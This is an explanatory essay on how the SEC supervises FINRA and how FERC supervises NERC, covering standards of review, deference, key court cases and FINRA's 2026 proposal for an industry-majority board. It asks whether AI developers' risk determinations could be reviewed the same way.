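# How the SEC and FERC Review Private Regulators, and Whether Frontier AI Risk Judgments Could Be Reviewed the Same Way

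## Two private regulators and the agencies above them

In the United States, two private corporations write and enforce rules that have the force of federal law. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates the firms that buy and sell securities for customers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the technical standards that protect the high-voltage power grid from cascading failures. Neither is part of the government, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC. Each agency can refuse to approve the rules of the corporation it supervises and can overturn its penalties.

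The arrangement dates from the 1930s in finance and from 2005 in electricity. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reviews several recent proposals to place a similar body over the companies that build the most capable AI models. Whether the arrangement would suit these companies depends a good deal on what the SEC and FERC review and how closely they review it.

FINRA is what lawyers call a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body, usually funded by its industry, that writes and enforces binding rules for that industry under a government agency's supervision. The term "self-regulation" also covers much looser arrangements. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024) describes a continuum from a single firm policing itself, through industry groups that issue their own standards, to private rulemakers under a government overseer. FINRA and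 NERC are at the supervised end, and firms in their industries cannot opt out. For the grid, Congress used a separate name, the Electric Reliability Organization (ERO), for the one body that FERC certifies to write and enforce reliability standards. NERC has been the ERO since 2006.

### Four levels

Both regimes have the same four levels. The lowest is a regulated firm, such as a brokerage or the owner of a power plant. Above it, a private body writes the rules, checks whether firms follow them and punishes those that do not. The supervising agency reviews the private body's work, and a federal court can review the agency's decisions.

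The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and penalties, and FERC reviews NERC's. Each private regulator drafts its rules and files them with its agency, which ordinarily takes public comment and then decides whether they may take effect. A brokerage that objects to a penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). NERC must file notice of each penalty with FERC, along with the record of its proceeding, and the penalized company can ask FERC to review the penalty.

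The agencies also have authority over the private bodies themselves. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC can suspend or revoke an SRO's registration and remove an officer or director who willfully breaks the law or the SRO's rules. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), written by two lawyers on FERC's staff, says that FERC approves NERC's bylaws, business plan and annual budget and can investigate NERC. The Constitution requires some control of this sort, because under the private nondelegation doctrine a private body may exercise government power only if a government agency has authority over it.

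### Who belongs and who pays

Thomas points out that broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account) have no real alternative to registering with FINRA, whereas companies listing their shares can choose among stock exchanges with different rules. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Fees from the industry fund its budget of $1.3 billion, only a little less than the SEC has to spend. Its board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

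NERC's standards bind all users, owners and operators of the "bulk-power system", whether or not they are members of NERC. The system includes the interconnected transmission network and the generation that keeps it stable, but not the local lines that run to houses. NERC keeps a registry of the companies that must comply. According to First and Faugust, the registry usually listed 1,200 to 1,400 companies, but it recently grew to more than 1,800 after FERC pushed to bring in the owners and operators of wind, solar and similar plants. Six regional entities, also private corporations, handle the audits and most of the enforcement under agreements that FERC approves.

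Different parties pay for private regulation in electricity than in finance. The U.S. Code requires the ERO to have rules that spread its dues and fees equitably "among end users", so electricity customers ultimately pay for NERC, rather than the utilities whose engineers help draft its standards.

The same statute requires the ERO to be independent of the companies that use, own or operate the grid, but also to give them fair representation in choosing its directors. These requirements are in tension. A committee with two representatives from each of ten industry sectors elects NERC's twelve trustees, and Macey and colleagues doubt that the resulting board is very independent. By their account, utilities are still a dominant voice inside NERC, and NERC leaves most of its data collection and modeling to companies in the market it regulates.

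### How brokers came under supervision

Groups of traders in New York and Philadelphia held themselves to common rules in the 1790s, according to FINRA's *Our History*. Stock exchanges developed the practice over the next century. When Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the crash of 1929 and the Depression, it left the exchanges in charge of their own members but made them register with the new agency and accept its supervision.

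That still left the dealers who traded outside the exchanges in informal networks. Congress passed the Maloney Act of 1938 to cover them. It allowed an association of dealers to register with the SEC and discipline its own members, while the SEC kept supplementary powers to regulate the dealers directly. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939.

In its account of its own origins, FINRA says the choice let Congress use the firms' expertise without enlarging the SEC or spending more of the taxpayers' money. The arrangement also served the firms' own interests, because members of a registered association could deal with one another at wholesale prices while outsiders had to pay retail. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* calls this "government-sanctioned cartelization" and counts it among the chief benefits for the firms that joined.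 The early NASD had little money, and its officers and committee members served without pay. It nevertheless remained the only association registered under its section of the securities laws until 2001, according to the SEC Historical Society. In 2007 it combined with the New York Stock Exchange's member-regulation, enforcement and arbitration functions to become FINRA, according to Potter's *FINRA*, a law-firm history.

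### How the grid followed

The electricity industry reached the same arrangement about seventy years later, after two blackouts. In 1965 much of the Northeast lost power for around thirteen hours, and Congress took up a bill to extend federal authority over reliability. Utilities opposed the bill and offered to form their own council. According to Macey and colleagues, twelve regional and area utility organizations signed the agreement that created NERC, then called a council, in June 1968. Its criteria were voluntary, enforced only by peer pressure and self-interest, because one utility's mistake could black out its neighbors.

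This worked well enough while most utilities were monopolies that could recover the cost of reliability from their customers. In the 1990s Congress and FERC opened the transmission lines to competing generators, and the utilities' common interest weakened. In December 1997 a panel NERC had convened recommended that the council become a body that could enforce mandatory standards under federal oversight. First and Faugust show that the redesign borrowed heavily from the SEC's model of supervised SROs. By February 1999 NERC's board had approved draft legislation for it. Several bills included the text over the next few years, but none passed.

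Then, on August 14, 2003, a power line in Ohio brushed against a tree that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to trim, and the line shut down. The electricity it had been carrying overloaded other lines, which shut down in turn. The alarm meant to warn the operators did not sound, and the staff had too little training to recognize what was happening. More than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada lost power. First and Faugust put the economic losses at about $10 billion, while Macey and colleagues report a range of $4.5 billion to $10 billion.

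Investigators found that companies had violated NERC's standards and that the violations contributed directly to the blackout. They also criticized NERC's position because it had no structural independence from the industry and no authority to make anyone comply. Macey and colleagues suggest that these findings could have supported giving the job to the government. Congress instead adopted a draft prepared under NERC's lead, almost word for word, in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made NERC's standards binding. FERC certified NERC as the ERO in July 2006 and later approved 83 standards as the first mandatory set.

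The argument for leaving such work with an industry usually has three parts, which Macey and colleagues draw from the academic literature. The firms know things that an outside regulator does not. They have reasons to police one another, because one firm's failure hurts the rest. And the industry's interests are close enough to the public's, or someone can hold the industry to account where they are not. NERC's former president Rick Sergel relied on the second point when he argued that the grid was "only as strong as its weakest link", so every owner wanted its neighbors to be careful. This reasoning works well when the owners are interconnected monopolies. Macey and colleagues think that it has weakened now that many of the companies on the grid compete with each other, and that an incumbent can gain from standards that hold back newcomers.

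### How hard a reviewer looks

When a rule or penalty reaches the supervising agency, the outcome depends heavily on the standard of review. This is the test a reviewer applies to someone else's decision, and it determines how readily the reviewer may overturn it.

Suppose a private grid regulator fines a utility $100,000 under a rule that requires it to trim trees before they endanger a line. The utility's expert measured a four-meter gap between branch and wire and thought it would last until the next scheduled trim. The regulator's engineers expected faster growth after a wet spring and concluded that the line was in danger. Both sides have measurements and sensible reasons. The reviewer reads the whole file and finds the utility's case slightly stronger.

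Under de novo review, the reviewer decides the matter afresh and owes the first decision no deference. The reviewer in this example thinks the line was safe, and so overturns the fine. But suppose the reviewer may overturn the fine only if no reasonable engineer could have reached the regulator's conclusion on this evidence. The reviewer would then uphold the fine despite still thinking the line was safe, because a wet spring is a reasonable ground for expecting the trees to grow fast.

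Deference explains the difference between the two outcomes. It is the weight a reviewer gives to a decision because of who made it, beyond the strength of the reasons offered. A reviewer who finds the engineers' report convincing simply agrees with it, so deference matters only when the reviewer is not convinced and lets the decision stand anyway.

The reviewer could also avoid choosing between the two experts. If the engineers had never explained where their growth estimate came from, the reviewer could remand the fine, which means sending it back to the regulator to reconsider. The regulator might then drop the fine or impose it again with a better explanation.

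Actual statutes are rarely as clear as the tests in this example. When FERC considers a proposed standard, it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. Moot's *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* takes up the dispute over how much deference that requires. Deference can also accumulate across levels. NERC must presume that certain regional proposals are sound unless someone shows otherwise, FERC gives due weight to NERC, and the courts defer to FERC. Macey and colleagues describe this as a kind of triple deference. A regional entity's technical judgment could in principle pass through all three levels without anyone deciding the question afresh.

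### The firm's own judgment

In frontier AI, the decision at issue is made by the developer itself rather than by a private regulator. Several developers of the most capable models have published frameworks that name danger thresholds, such as the ability to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and test new models against them. A risk determination is a developer's recorded judgment that a model does or does not reach a danger threshold, or that its safeguards are sufficient. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons required stricter safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards in place.

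In the four-level structure, the developer is the regulated firm. The SEC and FERC mostly review the private body one level above the firm, examining rules that FINRA or NERC wrote or penalties that they imposed. The agencies can also act on the firm directly. FERC, for instance, may order a company to comply with a standard and may penalize it. Even then, the agency normally decides whether the company broke a rule, not whether the company's own opinion about a danger was correct.

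The case for deference depends on who made the decision. The U.S. Code directs FERC to give due weight to the ERO's expertise, and it makes independence from grid companies a condition of the ERO's certification. The provision does not give the same weight to a utility's judgment that its own lines are safe. An AI developer probably knows its model better than any outsider does, which is the usual reason to defer, but a finding of low risk also makes it easier for the developer to release its product. An agency that reviewed developers' risk determinations directly would be reviewing the work of experts who lack the independence Congress required of the ERO. If an AI standards body reviewed those determinations first, the agency would instead review that body's decisions, which is a more familiar task. The standards body would still have to decide how far to trust the developer.

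## How the SEC reviews a rule that FINRA or an exchange proposes

FINRA, the New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq and every other exchange must go through the SEC to change their rules, under the procedure in Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The Act defines "rules" to include their by-laws and many of their official interpretations. FINRA therefore needs the SEC's consent to change the makeup of its own board, as well as to change what brokers may tell their customers.

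### From filing to decision

The SRO starts by filing Form 19b-4. It must supply the text of the change, explain its purpose, argue that it fits the Act and describe the burden it would place on competition. It must also post the filing on its website within two business days. SEC staff can return an incomplete filing, normally within seven business days. Otherwise the SEC publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may comment, usually for 21 days.

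Within 45 days of publication, the SEC must approve the change, disapprove it, or open formal proceedings to decide whether to disapprove it. The SEC can extend this deadline to 90 days if it publishes its reasons or the SRO agrees. If it opens proceedings, it must tell the SRO what grounds for disapproval it is considering and decide within 180 days of publication. It can extend that deadline once, by up to 60 days, for a maximum of 240 days. SEC staff issue many of these orders under authority delegated by the commissioners, and someone who objects can ask the commissioners to review the decision.

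Even small changes can take the extra time. FINRA (2020) asked to align the grounds for removing members of its internal appeals council with the grounds for removing its governors, and the papers for that filing include an extension as well as the approval order. A more substantial filing, on underwriting terms and private placements, reached the SEC on January 22, 2026, and the SEC (2026) issued a release on it three months later, on April 23.

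If the SEC misses a deadline, the Act treats the change as approved. Congress added this default in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and it gives SROs some protection if the SEC fails to act on a filing. But it fits badly with the rest of section 19(b), which allows a change only after the SEC has examined it and made a favorable finding. A default approval includes no findings, so a court would have no reasoning to review.

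New fees, interpretations of existing rules, and changes that concern only the SRO's administration take effect as soon as the SRO files them. SEC regulations also allow this for changes that the SRO describes as non-controversial, meaning that they do not significantly affect investors or competition, though the SRO normally cannot apply these for the first 30 days. The SEC has 60 days from the filing to suspend any of these changes, and if it does, it must open proceedings.

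Public comment on immediately effective filings comes after they take effect. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*, a running list of FINRA's filings, includes one of September 18, 2026 that revised the timetable for changes to FINRA's fee schedule. It took effect immediately, with comments due by October 14. By-law changes can also take effect immediately. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; MIAX PEARL, LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026) records that one exchange, MIAX PEARL, used such a filing to create a role for observers.

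The SRO chooses which track to claim, so the SEC's 60-day power to suspend a rule is an important check. But SEC staff have to notice the problem in time, and they have many filings to read. The filing numbers on FINRA's *Rule Filings* page had reached 29 for 2026. Exchanges, which constantly adjust their fees, file much more often. The New York Stock Exchange alone made 91 filings in 2016.

### What the SEC has to find

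The SEC must approve a proposed change if it finds the change "consistent with" the Act and with the regulations that apply to the SRO, even if the SEC would have written a different rule. If it does not make this finding, it must disapprove the change, so evenly balanced evidence is not enough for approval.

For FINRA, "consistent with" refers mainly to a list of requirements in section 15A(b). FINRA's rules must be designed to prevent fraud and manipulation, promote fair dealing, and protect investors and the public interest. They may not permit unfair discrimination among customers or dealers, and they may not burden competition unless the burden is necessary or appropriate to the Act's purposes. Section 6(b) has a similar list for exchanges. These phrases are broad, so in practice the result of a review depends a good deal on who has to prove what.

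The SEC's rules of practice put the burden on the SRO to show that its proposed change is consistent with the Act. The SRO's filing must be detailed enough to support that finding, and merely asserting consistency is not enough. So if the SEC is left unsure, it should disapprove the change. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but section 19(b) contains no similar requirement.

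Bitcoin exchange-traded products show how much this burden can matter. From 2018 to March 2023, the SEC disapproved more than 20 exchange filings to list products that would hold bitcoin itself, according to a January 2024 statement by then-chair Gary Gensler. The SEC usually found that the exchange had not shown it could detect fraud and manipulation in the underlying market, and the SEC did not have to prove that manipulation was happening.

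That run of refusals is probably unusual, since it concerned one contested product and many of the filings raised the same problem. The number of disapprovals is also a poor measure of how strict the SEC is, because an SRO that expects to lose can amend or withdraw its proposal. FINRA amended part of its proposal to exempt certain collective trust funds from its rules on initial public offerings before the SEC approved it on October 2, 2026. A high approval rate could mean that the SEC approves proposals with little scrutiny or that SROs have learned what it will accept.

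The SEC can also change an SRO's rules without waiting for the SRO to file a proposal. Section 19(c) lets it add to, delete from or repeal those rules through its own rulemaking, after giving notice and an opportunity for oral presentations. It may do so to ensure that the SRO is fairly run, to bring the rules into line with the Act or otherwise to further the Act's purposes. The power does not extend to clearing agencies, the SROs that settle trades. FERC has no equivalent power, since it can send a NERC standard back but cannot rewrite it.

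The SEC's power under Section 19(c) has limits. In 1988 the SEC used it to adopt Rule 19c-4, which barred exchanges from listing companies that took voting power away from their existing shareholders. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990) because it thought Congress had left the division of voting power within companies largely to state law. The exchanges later adopted similar policies themselves, with the SEC's approval. So an agency may still get a rule it cannot impose if the private regulator is willing to propose it. Courts have since disagreed about the limits of this approach.

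### Taking the clearing house's word

A person harmed by an SEC order can challenge it in a federal appeals court. The court reviews whether the SEC had substantial evidence and gave a rational explanation, not whether the rule is a good one. This standard is fairly easy to meet, but the SEC has failed it by trusting an SRO too much.

The leading example concerns the Options Clearing Corporation (OCC), the only clearing agency for standardized options listed on American exchanges. In 2014 OCC decided it needed more money in reserve against its business, operational and pension risks. It had $25 million and wanted another $222 million immediately, plus $117 million it could call on later. Five of the twelve options exchanges owned OCC, and under its Capital Plan those five would supply the money.

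In return, they would receive dividends. OCC had previously collected more in fees than it expected to need and returned the excess to the clearing members who had paid. Under the plan, roughly half of the unused fees would go to the five owners instead. A trading firm called Susquehanna International Group, a clearing member, and two exchanges that owned no part of OCC objected that the owners would earn too much. The size of the dividend mattered legally because an unjustifiably large dividend could burden competition, harm investors or discriminate unfairly among OCC's users.

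The SEC approved the plan in early 2016. It found the dividends reasonable because OCC's board, with help from independent financial experts, had found them reasonable. The D.C. Circuit sent the order back to the SEC. Chief Judge Merrick Garland (2017), writing for the court in *Susquehanna International Group, LLP v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, asked who these experts were, how the SEC knew they were independent, and how they had measured the owners' costs and risks. The SEC had not answered these questions in its order, and it did not appear to have identified the experts or seen their work.

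At oral argument the SEC defended its approval by describing the plan as the result of arm's-length bargaining on OCC's board, which had approved it by a supermajority. Garland was not persuaded, because the five owners were effectively on both sides of the deal. They could veto certain proposals, only four of the nine directors who represented clearing members had voted for the plan, and the exchanges that owned no stake in OCC had no seat on the board.

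The court's more basic objection, which would have applied even to a better board, was that Congress told the SEC to make its own findings and determinations. If an SRO's ordinary decision-making procedure were enough to justify a proposal, the SEC could approve nearly anything the SRO sent it. Garland wrote that the SEC "should have critically reviewed OCC's analysis or performed its own."

The SEC has to see OCC's analysis and test it, which is less than de novo review. It does not have to build its own model of OCC's pension risk, and it can agree with OCC for OCC's reasons. In the terms introduced earlier, the private regulator may persuade the SEC, but the SEC may not defer to it on the findings that the Act assigns to the SEC.

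Garland found the same problem elsewhere in the order. The SEC had accepted OCC's capital target because OCC said it had been methodical. It had concluded that customers would pay lower fees by looking only at what they paid upfront and ignoring the refunds they would lose, relying on OCC's remark that a "possibly significant" portion of refunds never reached the end customers anyway. The plan also allowed OCC to end refunds permanently and later resume dividends, but at one point the SEC wrote that both would end, a mistake its lawyer conceded.

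The decision was consistent with earlier cases. In *NetCoalition v. SEC* (2010), the same court had thrown out the approval of another SRO's rule, partly because the SEC relied on the SRO's self-serving statements. A 1978 ruling had faulted the SEC for deferring to a clearing agency's business judgment on a question that the Act governs.

An AI developer could easily present a risk determination to an outside reviewer the way OCC presented its dividend rate in *Susquehanna*, as a conclusion with a description of the company's process and a reference to outside experts. A reviewer held to the *Susquehanna* standard would need the test results, the experts' reports, and staff who could find the weak points in both.

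The court ordered a much weaker remedy than its reasoning suggested. It sent the order back to the SEC without cancelling it, because the SEC might be able to justify the plan and unwinding it in the meantime would be disruptive. Both the SEC and OCC had assured the court that unwinding would still be possible later. The plan, in force since 2015, stayed in force while the SEC reviewed it again.

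The SEC finished its review in February 2019 and this time disapproved the plan. It concluded that it lacked enough information to find that OCC had followed its own by-laws, which require OCC to promptly notify exchanges that own no stake in it of certain competitively significant matters (SEC, 2019). The burden of proof worked as intended, because a gap in the record counted against the SRO. But by then the plan had operated for about four years without a valid finding to support it.

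### Inconsistency and overreach

Courts also overturn the SEC when it is too skeptical. In June 2022 the SEC rejected a proposal by the exchange NYSE Arca to list shares in the Grayscale Bitcoin Trust, although the SEC had recently approved similar products based on bitcoin futures, contracts whose price closely follows that of bitcoin. The D.C. Circuit set the rejection aside in *Grayscale Investments v. SEC* (2023) because the SEC had not adequately explained why it treated similar products differently. In January 2024 the SEC approved a group of bitcoin products, including Grayscale's.

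The SRO still bears the burden of proof, but under *Grayscale* the SEC must apply that burden evenly, and the next applicant can cite each approval as a precedent. This gives the SEC some reason to be careful about approving the first product of its kind.

In *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC* (2024), the problem was the rule's subject matter. Nasdaq had proposed that most companies listed on it publish statistics on the diversity of their boards and either have at least two diverse directors or explain why they did not. Generally, one had to identify as a woman and the other as a member of an underrepresented minority or as LGBTQ+. The SEC approved the rules in August 2021. It regarded the research on whether diverse boards improve company performance as mixed, and relied instead on evidence that many investors wanted the information.

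A three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the approval in 2023. The full court then reheard the case and vacated the approval by nine votes to eight. Judge Andrew Oldham wrote for the majority that a rule must have a real connection to the purposes of the Exchange Act, which he described chiefly as preventing fraud, manipulation and harmful speculation and promoting competition in the securities markets. He considered disclosure a means to these ends, and held that investors' interest in a piece of information does not by itself bring it within the Act. He reasoned that the SEC's theory would let an exchange require companies to disclose almost anything.

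Judge Stephen Higginson, writing for the eight dissenters, put more emphasis on the fact that a private company had made the rule. In his view, Nasdaq had chosen its own listing terms, and Congress gave the SEC only a limited role in reviewing them. The majority answered, in effect, that the statute does not allow more just because a private company wrote the rule.

The disagreement matters for any plan to have a private body write rules that its supervising agency could not easily write itself. Proponents value such bodies for their flexibility, but after *Alliance*, at least in the Fifth Circuit, the bodies' rules must stay within the purposes Congress wrote into the supervising agency's statute. A new AI standards body could meet that requirement more easily if its statute named the dangers it was meant to address. A body that relied on the securities laws for its authority would have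 to justify each safety rule as protecting investors, and might lose in court by a vote or two, depending on the judges.

### What a rule filing does not reveal

Under Section 19(b), the SEC reviews the rules an SRO proposes, but the worst known failure at NASD, FINRA's predecessor, was in how it applied its existing rules.

In the early 1990s NASD owned Nasdaq, where dealers called market makers quoted the prices at which they would buy and sell. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at a quarter of a dollar or more, at their customers' expense. The SEC investigated and found that dealers had followed a common pricing convention. It also found that NASD had been lax about enforcing dealers' other duties, such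 as honoring quoted prices and reporting trades on time.

The SEC brought its case against NASD on August 8, 1996. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026), the SEC found that NASD had not overseen the Nasdaq market adequately and that market makers had exercised undue influence over NASD's operations and regulatory work. NASD settled and accepted 14 undertakings. One required independent public and non-industry members to fill at least half of its board seats. Another protected an internal audit staff that answered to a committee with a public and non-industry majority. NASD also agreed to spend an additional $100 million over five years on policing the market.

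This is one of the securities industry's clearest cases of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. The SEC had been reviewing NASD's rule filings throughout, but NASD would not have disclosed in a filing that it intended to be lenient with market makers. Its leniency came to light only through outside research and an investigation.

The SEC relies on inspections to find problems of this kind. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. In its first review, in 2012, GAO found that the SEC regularly inspected the programs it considered most important to investors, such as FINRA's examinations of brokers and its surveillance of trading, but had done little or nothing to examine other parts of FINRA, including governance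 and executive pay. GAO also found that FINRA did not regularly check whether its existing rules worked, and recommended that the SEC encourage it to do so.

Oversight improved afterwards. By the time of GAO's 2018 review, the SEC was inspecting FINRA's governance, and GAO found that these inspections followed the SEC's internal guidance. In 2021 GAO still thought the SEC could do more to meet its own goals for supervising FINRA. These reviews examined how the SEC plans and conducts its oversight, so they cannot show whether its inspectors would detect problems like those at the NASD.

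### The proposal to give industry a majority

Thirty years later, FINRA wants to undo one of the settlement's main safeguards. On November 2, 2026, it filed a proposal to restructure its board, and the SEC lists a notice of by-law amendments dated November 10.

FINRA's board currently has 22 to 25 members, according to its *Election Notice* (2026). The chief executive and ten industry governors take 11 of those seats, which leaves 11 to 14 for public governors. Small firms and large firms each have three of the industry seats, and mid-size firms have one. Governors serve three-year terms and generally may not serve more than two in a row.

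Bureaucracy Times reports that the new board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public governors. It puts the public share of the combined industry and public seats at 41.7 to 47.4 percent, which corresponds to five of 12 seats on the smallest board and nine of 19 on the largest.

| | Present board | Proposed board |
|---|---|---|
| Total members | 22 to 25 | 13 to 20 |
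| Industry governors | 10 | 7 to 10 |
| Public governors | 11 to 14 | 5 to 9 |
| Chief executive | 1 | 1 |
| Limit on consecutive service | 6 years | 9 years |

The phrase "industry majority" slightly overstates the change. Industry has a majority of the whole board when it leads by two seats, but exactly half when it leads by one, because the chief executive holds the remaining seat. On a board of 20, the ten industry governors would need one more vote to pass a motion that everyone else opposed. They might well get it from the chief executive, whom the board appoints.

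Committees would change too, because industry members could form the majority on those that handle executive functions, finance, nominations and regulatory policy. The Audit Committee would keep its public majority and public chair. The changes to the nominating and regulatory policy committees may matter most over time, since the nominating committee helps decide who joins the board and the regulatory policy committee helps shape the rules that FINRA later files with the SEC.

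FINRA argues that a smaller board would work more efficiently, let firms of different sizes and business models take part more fully, and draw better on the industry's expertise. Its main answer to the history is that NASD's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflict between running a market and policing the dealers on it. FINRA also points to safeguards that would remain: professional staff control enforcement decisions, independent adjudicators hear cases, internal auditors check the organization, and the SEC supervises all of it.

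The sale of Nasdaq removed part of the problem in the 1996 case, because the regulator no longer profits from a market whose dealers it has to discipline. But the SEC also found undue influence over regulation itself, and brokerages still have an interest in lighter rules and smaller fines, even without Nasdaq. The remaining safeguards mostly protect individual cases from interference. They do less to protect the board's decisions about which rules to propose, how much to spend on examinations and whom to hire to run FINRA.

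Critics in Congress already regard FINRA as too close to the industry. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reports that Representative Lisa McClain, a Michigan Republican, called FINRA's arbitration system an "industry-run private justice system" at a House subcommittee hearing. Her Restoring Accountability in Market Supervision Act would transfer FINRA's powers to write rules, examine firms and enforce the law to the SEC. The bill has made little progress. An industry majority on FINRA's board would give the bill's supporters a better argument, although McClain's remarks at the hearing were about arbitration, not the board.

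Brokerages do not necessarily think they control FINRA. The Daily Upside quotes Larry Shumbres, the head of a financial technology firm, who said that the advisors, broker-dealers and asset managers he hears from would all prefer to report directly to the SEC, which he thinks has fewer rules. His account is secondhand, but it is some evidence against a simple theory of capture, because firms that controlled their regulator would presumably want to keep it. It fits better with the view that the industry pays for and partly governs FINRA but often resents it. Some firms may want seats on FINRA's board because of that resentment.

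Under section 19(b), the SEC does not have to decide whether the new board would be better than the old one. The Act requires FINRA to give its members fair representation in choosing directors and administering its affairs, and to have at least one director who represents issuers and investors and has no ties to a brokerage. A board with five public governors could easily meet both requirements. Opponents will have a stronger case under the broader requirement that FINRA's rules protect investors and the public interest. *Susquehanna* should help them there, because under that decision the SEC cannot simply accept FINRA's statement that the old conflicts are gone. It has to look at the evidence, including how the board and its committees have divided when the interests of firms and investors differed.

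The 1996 undertaking is a separate obstacle because it calls for at least half of the board to be public or non-industry, and the proposed public share is below half. Bureaucracy Times reports that FINRA has applied separately for relief from the undertaking on board and committee composition. The deadlines in section 19(b) apply to the rule filing, not to this application. Even if the SEC let the filing take effect by default, FINRA would still need the agency to release it from the settlement before it could seat an industry majority.

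As of late November 2026, the SEC had not ruled on the filing. Counting from the SEC's notice of November 10, the first 45 days end on December 25, and the outer limit of 240 days falls on July 8, 2027. The actual dates will be slightly later because the clock starts when the Federal Register publishes the notice. FINRA argues in part that the SEC will still provide oversight. The Daily Upside reports that hundreds of employees left the SEC in 2025, so the commissioners will also have to judge how much oversight their agency can provide.

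## How FERC reviews a reliability standard that NERC proposes

A NERC standard usually takes longer to reach FERC than a FINRA rule does to reach the SEC, because the companies that must obey it normally vote on it first. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, requires NERC to give public notice, take comments and balance the interests involved when it develops a standard. FERC then decides whether the standard becomes binding.

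### Drafting and voting

A standard begins with a written request that gives its purpose, its scope and the reasons for it. According to FERC's *Order on Compliance Filing* (2011), NERC posts the request for public comment, and its Standards Committee votes on whether to go ahead. If the committee approves the request, it appoints a drafting team made up largely of industry volunteers. The team publishes a draft, arranges field tests if needed, answers the comments and revises the text.

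The draft then needs a two-thirds majority in an industry ballot. NERC weights the votes by sector so that a large group cannot win on numbers alone. Suppose 90 utilities vote for a draft and 10 large electricity customers vote against it. The draft has 90 percent support by headcount, but if the two sectors count equally, it has only 50 percent and fails.

Members who vote no can give their reasons. Under the rules in force in 2010, even one no vote with reasons forced a second ballot. The team answered the objections, revised the draft if it wished and put it to the members again. Only a draft that passed went to NERC's board of trustees and, if the board adopted it, to FERC. Slightly more than a third of the weighted vote could therefore keep a standard from reaching either body, and anyone who wanted to revive the subject had to start again with a new request.

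### The test FERC applies

FERC may approve a standard if it finds the standard "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest." Congress took these words from older law on electricity rates, and they give little guidance on technical questions such as how far trees should be from power lines. In Order No. 672, a 2006 rule, FERC listed more specific factors it would consider.

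Under Order No. 672, a standard should be designed to achieve a specific reliability goal by technically sound means. It should state clearly who has to comply, what they have to do and what penalties they risk. It should give companies a reasonable time to comply and restrict competition no more than reliability requires. NERC may consider cost and does not have to demand the industry's best practice. But FERC said it would not accept a "lowest common denominator", a compromise based on the industry's least effective practice, if that practice did not adequately protect the grid.

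FERC has more freedom over timing than the SEC, because section 215 sets no deadline for its decision and no standard becomes binding until FERC approves it.

### What "due weight" requires

Under section 215(d)(2), FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise on the content of a standard. It must also give due weight to the expertise of a regional entity that covers a whole interconnection, a large grid whose generators are all synchronized. FERC may not defer on a standard's effect on competition.

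A single standard can raise questions about both engineering and competition. If NERC proposed that every generator install expensive protective equipment, FERC would give weight to NERC's engineers' view that the equipment prevents blackouts, but it would have to decide for itself whether the cost would drive small generators out of the market. The companies that vote on NERC's standards compete with one another, so there is good reason not to defer to them on competition. The two questions are hard to separate in practice, and in Order No. 672 FERC declined to adopt a general test for balancing reliability against competition.

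Congress did not define "due weight", and FERC acknowledged in its *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration, and Denying Request* (2010) that it had not given much guidance on the phrase. FERC had decided that "due weight" does not create a presumption in favor of NERC's standards, and that NERC has to justify each one. The order adds that if NERC does not explain a standard adequately, FERC has nothing to give due weight to.

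On this reading, FERC gives weight to the expertise in NERC's filing, not to NERC's status. That is close to no deference, since any reviewer should consider good reasons. But "due weight" has sometimes made the difference in a FERC decision. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* describes how FERC's staff criticized NERC's first tree-trimming standard as too lax and suggested a stricter one. NERC replied that its version was based on extensive technical work and that the staff's version would impose an exorbitant burden. FERC sided with NERC, citing due weight.

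Moot wants FERC to go much further and approve any standard for which NERC gives a rational explanation, even if FERC would have chosen differently. Courts apply roughly this test to agencies under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). They ask whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem and gave an explanation that fits the evidence. In return for this deference, NERC would send FERC a short summary of the issues and alternatives its drafting team discussed. Moot complains that NERC often sends hundreds of pages of comments and replies, with no technical report explaining its choices.

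He mainly argues that NERC and the industry together know more than FERC, that Congress gave them the job of drafting the standards, and that their process is more open than FERC's. He also notes that FERC has deferred to industry before. In 1996 it adopted 40 business standards from a gas-industry board without change because it thought the industry's consensus deserved "great weight".

Moot was FERC's general counsel when it issued some of its early reliability orders, and he later represented utilities on reliability issues. His case is strongest on expertise and weaker on accountability. He gives NERC a slight edge on accountability because the companies that must follow a standard vote on it, but those votes make NERC accountable to the companies it regulates rather than to the people who lose power in a blackout. FERC also employs its own engineers, so it can check a technical claim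 better than a court can.

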